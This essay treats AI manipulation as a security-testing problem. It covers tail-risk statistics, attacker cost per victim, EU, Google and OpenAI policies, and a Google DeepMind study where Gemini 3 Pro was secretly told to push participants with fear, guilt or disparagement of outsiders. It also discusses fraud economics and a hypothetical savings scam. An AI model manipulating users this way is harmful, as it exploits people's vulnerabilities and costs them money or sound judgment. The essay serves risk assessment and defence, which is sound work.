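The testers should also be free to learn from their failures, as a real fraudster would. But if they try many scripts, one may do well by luck. Suppose they try 100 scripts on ten people each, and every script works on 10 percent of people in general. There is about a 72 percent chance that at least one script will work on four or more of its ten people. The testers therefore need to try the most successful script on new people before they report how well it works.

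### Two points on average, and no failures in a thousand

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 2 points on average may have moved everyone by 2 points, or it may have moved one person in 40 by 80 points and nobody else. In the second case, a swindler who used it on a thousand people would have 25 victims who went from firm disbelief to near certainty.

An assessor can tell these patterns apart using data that most trials already collect. People's ratings vary a little from one day to the next even when nobody tries to persuade them. If these changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a uniform shift leaves the standard deviation at 15, while 25 very large shifts raise it to about 19.5. The simplest solution is to publish the share of people who moved by at least 20, 40 and 80 points. The same shares should be published for a control group, because a few people will always misread the scale.

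Rarer weaknesses are harder to find. If a message would ruin one person in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including nobody who is vulnerable to it.

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no serious failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.3 percent, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.997^1,000, or about 5 percent. That bound still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million people. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million participants.

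The same trial gives a minimum for the attacker's cost per victim. If each conversation costs ten cents and at most 0.3 percent succeed, the attacker would spend at least $33 per victim on average, which would not deter someone who steals $500 each time.

These figures hold only for attacks like those in the trial and for people like those who took part. An attacker with a better script, or with a list of people who have fallen for scams before, may do much better. The trial gives little evidence of how well such an attacker would do, just as testing FFmpeg on random video files gave little evidence about the file that crashes it.

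### Rules about harm and rules about ability

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal or manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm" (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

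A rule about outcomes partly avoids the problem that the mind has no specification. But harm often becomes visible only after a product is in use, so until then somebody has to judge what is "likely". A practice that ruins one user in 10,000 is unlikely to ruin any particular user, but it would ruin 5,000 people if 50 million used the product.

Google has instead set a threshold for what its models can do. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the April 2026 wording. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

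Two features of this framework come directly from security practice. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power to approximate what someone misusing it could achieve. They also set an alert level that a model should trigger before it reaches the threshold.

However, Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no numbers for it, so it is unclear whether a model that moves a few people 80 points would meet the requirement of "substantially". The definition's reference to "expected harm" is more useful, because expected harm is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability, which gives weight to rare disasters. The April 2026 version of the framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover risks such as biological weapons but not manipulation, so a chatbot that drew a few hundred people into delusions might stay below every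 threshold. Google would then have to deal with it under other policies.

The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The lack of numerical thresholds makes this worse, because outsiders cannot check whether a model has exceeded a limit that isn't precisely defined.

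### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About two thirds of them then talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them toward one option. The rest read cards that favored one option.

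In half the conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not.

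More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, the model changed opinions and actions about equally well with and without the orders. But the orders helped it strengthen people's existing preferences about investments and reverse their preferences about supplements. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to persuade people, while those in which it disparaged a group of outsiders were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may, for example, have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

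Akbulut and colleagues conclude that assessors should measure how often a model tries to manipulate separately from how often it succeeds. The two rates matter for different threat models. Suppose model A manipulates in 30 percent of conversations and succeeds in 1 percent of those, while model B manipulates in 3 percent and succeeds in 20 percent. In ordinary use, A misleads 3 people in 1,000 and B misleads 6, so a company that counted only attempts would wrongly think B was safer. A criminal who could order either model to manipulate everyone would mislead 10 people in 1,000 with A and 200 with B.

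The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least on supplements, perhaps partly because the cards about supplements looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive themselves. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reassuring result from one country or subject may therefore not hold in another.

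The study has some gaps as a security test. It reports how many people in each group changed their minds or acted, not how far the most affected people moved. The model's instructions were not improved after each failure, and its success rate includes people it persuaded with good reasons. Even if none of the roughly 6,700 participants who talked to the model had come to serious harm, the upper 95 percent confidence bound would still be about 450 cases per million users.

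### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing and releasing its models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recalls that the highest risk level applied to a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act against their own interest. This standard depends on how many people a model could persuade, which is more informative than the average shift in belief. But a model that could ruin one person in a hundred would fall far short of it.

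OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its recent models had by then reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

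OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria, and that many of the dangers of persuasion need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to handle these dangers through rules for its models' behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

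This reasoning is fairly strong for propaganda campaigns, because their success depends on how many people see a message and whom those people trust, which researchers cannot measure by testing the model alone. The reasoning is weaker for persuasion in private conversations, which researchers can measure before release. The criteria also fit an engineered virus better than a slow accumulation of small harms. Swindling 20 million people out of $10,000 each would do $200 billion of damage, but the damage would be spread across 20 million conversations instead of occurring in a single event.

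Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the harms of persuasion as ordinary and reversible, and doubts they will stay that way. OpenAI's approach to other risks gives this worry some support. The company treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what attackers may get out of the model, because attackers keep finding better methods. The results of a persuasion trial would call for the same caution, but OpenAI had stopped running specific tests of persuasion.

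OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European code and a California law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but it has no risk levels yet for manipulation, where it expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. In August 2026 the company was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

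The table compares how far these approaches answer a security engineer's questions.

| Question | AI Act, Article 5 | Google's threshold and study | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | Significant harm | Severe harm in the threshold, mild stand-ins in the study | Distorted behavior, such as interference in an election |
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone responsible for a banned practice | Someone who misuses the model | Mainly groups that run influence campaigns |
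| What does a success cost? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What happens to the most affected people? | A ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Results for whole groups only | No estimate |
| Does the attacker adapt? | No answer | Stronger versions of the model, but fixed instructions in the study | Monitoring can follow real attackers |
| Does the assessment cover the whole procedure? | Yes, if it counts only harm that other safeguards fail to stop | Partly, through small decisions about money | Partly, through real incidents |

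The most serious gap is the missing cost of the attack. Without it, nobody can compare the attack's cost with its proceeds, or notice when a scam that was impractical last year has become profitable.

### Where the comparison with software misleads

Engineers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maintainers privately, wait for a fix, and then publish the details. By then, anyone who has installed the fix is protected from that flaw. Nobody can patch a person this way, so publishing a human weakness has different effects.

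Suppose researchers find a series of six messages that persuades 5 percent of people to hand over their savings. If they publish the messages, a swindler needs to read them only once, while millions of potential victims would each have to read them, remember them and recognize them under pressure. If they keep the messages secret, banks and telephone companies won't know what to look for. A reasonable compromise would be to give the messages to organizations that can block the payments, and to publish only the success rate and advice on protection. Akbulut and colleagues decided to release their testing materials, which seems sensible because swindlers already know how to use fear and guilt.

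Testing manipulation also differs from testing software attacks, because a participant remembers the first attempt. An attacker who must test each draft on a new person will need many people.

Security testing also tends to count any success by the attacker as a failure of the system. If a chatbot persuades 30 percent of smokers to quit and 30 percent of savers to buy a worthless fund, a test that counts only changes of mind will give both results the same score. An assessor therefore has to specify in advance which changes would be errors. The easiest way is to test whether people can be persuaded to believe clearly false claims or make choices that are clearly bad for them.

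### Testing without hurting anyone

Clearly bad choices are also the ones researchers should not induce. Suppose a chatbot causes a lasting delusion in one user in 10,000. A study would need about 30,000 people for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and on average it would harm three of them. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, which is one reason they measured only mild outcomes.

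Even a mild test usually involves deception. Participants in their study believed they were trying out an investment platform or a health service, or helping local civic groups. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the civic groups. They told participants the truth afterwards through a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, and an ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. To protect the deception, they stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look up the civic groups. This made the test less realistic, because looking something up is one of the best defenses against a lie in ordinary life.

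Getting consent for a test that depends on surprise remains a problem, as Melton acknowledged. A reader of Schneier's post on cognitive security called this the "consent paradox" and warned that testing and repairing mental weaknesses could itself become manipulation.

Some companies handle a smaller version of this problem by telling employees that fake scam emails will arrive at some point in the year. Researchers could similarly ask volunteers to accept an unspecified deception within the next six months, with firm limits and a right to stop. This is fairer, but the warning may make people more careful than usual. An ethical study would also have to exclude people in a mental health crisis. These may be the people a chatbot harms most, in which case the study would understate the risk.

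Researchers therefore use substitutes, and each has a different weakness.

**Simulated targets.** A language model can play the person under attack, which allows millions of attempts without hurting anyone. But simulated people behave differently from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants, the persuading model produced manipulative techniques more often than it did with real people. Simulations are probably least reliable for unusual people, because there is less information about how such people react.

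The Google DeepMind study measured a mild stand-in for serious harm. Participants could give up part of a small bonus, of up to $3 in the American policy experiments, to support a cause. This is a real decision, but $3 is far less than a person's savings. If 20 percent of people give up $3, the share who would give up $3,000 could be 2 percent or 0.002 percent. Researchers could offer bonuses of $1, $10 and $50 and measure how quickly the success rate falls, but they would still have to guess how the trend continues for larger sums.

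**Observed usage** in real conversations shows harm, including harm to people whom no ethics board would let into an experiment. But the data arrive only after the harm has happened, lack a control group, and miss people who never mention what happened to them. A company can monitor only its own service, so it cannot observe a criminal who runs a freely available model on his own computer.

These methods can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Researchers could search for attacks on simulated people, test the most effective ones on volunteers with small sums of money, and check whether similar conversations come before reported losses among real users. Agreement among all three would be much better evidence than any one alone. But none of them detects influence that builds up over years well. A simulation may not capture it, an experiment ends too soon, and a company's records may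 show only the part that took place on its own service.

### Living with imperfect security

If nobody can show that people are secure, it may be enough to keep the damage tolerable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made this case for computers in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010). He noted that experts had predicted a digital catastrophe for decades, yet none had happened, and the world economy had done well with very insecure machines. He concluded that people cannot build secure systems and would not put up with them if they could, because they want more flexibility than such systems allow. Security is only a means to other goals, he argued, so society only needs to keep insecurity below a certain level.

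Odlyzko's best example is the fax signature. Anyone with scissors and glue could forge one, but businesses relied on them for years while engineers worked on secure digital signatures. A forged fax seldom did serious harm, because the transaction usually also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. Societies also protect themselves by slowing things down and keeping records for later checks, such as paper copies of electronic votes. Attackers also make mistakes. A clever thief who wants to steal on a large scale needs accomplices to launder the money, and each additional accomplice makes a stupid mistake more likely.

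The argument carries over well to persuasion. A person's judgment may be as easy to fool as a fax machine, but friends, banks, courts and rival newspapers can help protect them. Google reasons similarly about its manipulation threshold. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society would have ways to defend itself.

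The argument could fail if AI makes manipulation cheaper, for reasons Odlyzko himself gives. He notes that many known weaknesses went unused because attackers have limited resources, and that computer networks are dangerous because they make actions cheaper, faster and more widespread. Suppose a fraud works on one person in 1,000 and brings in $500 per victim. If a human swindler spends $5 worth of time on each conversation, each victim costs $5,000 and the fraud is not worth attempting. If an AI system holds each conversation for ten cents, each victim costs $100. A weakness that society could safely ignore then earns the attacker $400 per victim, even though people are no more gullible than before.

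AI could also weaken the protection that comes from context. The criminals who defrauded Arup faked a whole meeting, so the employee's colleagues seemed to confirm the request. Software can also do some of the work of human accomplices, which leaves them fewer chances to make mistakes.

Odlyzko could answer that AI makes only some steps cheaper. A thief still has to get money out of the banking system, which may still require accomplices, and banks can use AI to look for suspicious payments. This is a good reply for fraud, but many harms of persuasion don't depend on a final step like this. Someone who spends every evening alone with a chatbot can develop a delusion without any money changing hands, and may have few friends left to provide context.

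How long societies can live with imperfect security depends on costs that assessors could measure. They could repeat the same attack every year, using the best models available and keeping to the same ethical limits. If the attack's cost per victim fell from $5,000 to $600 in a year, banks would know to tighten their checks before a fraud yielding $500 per victim became profitable.
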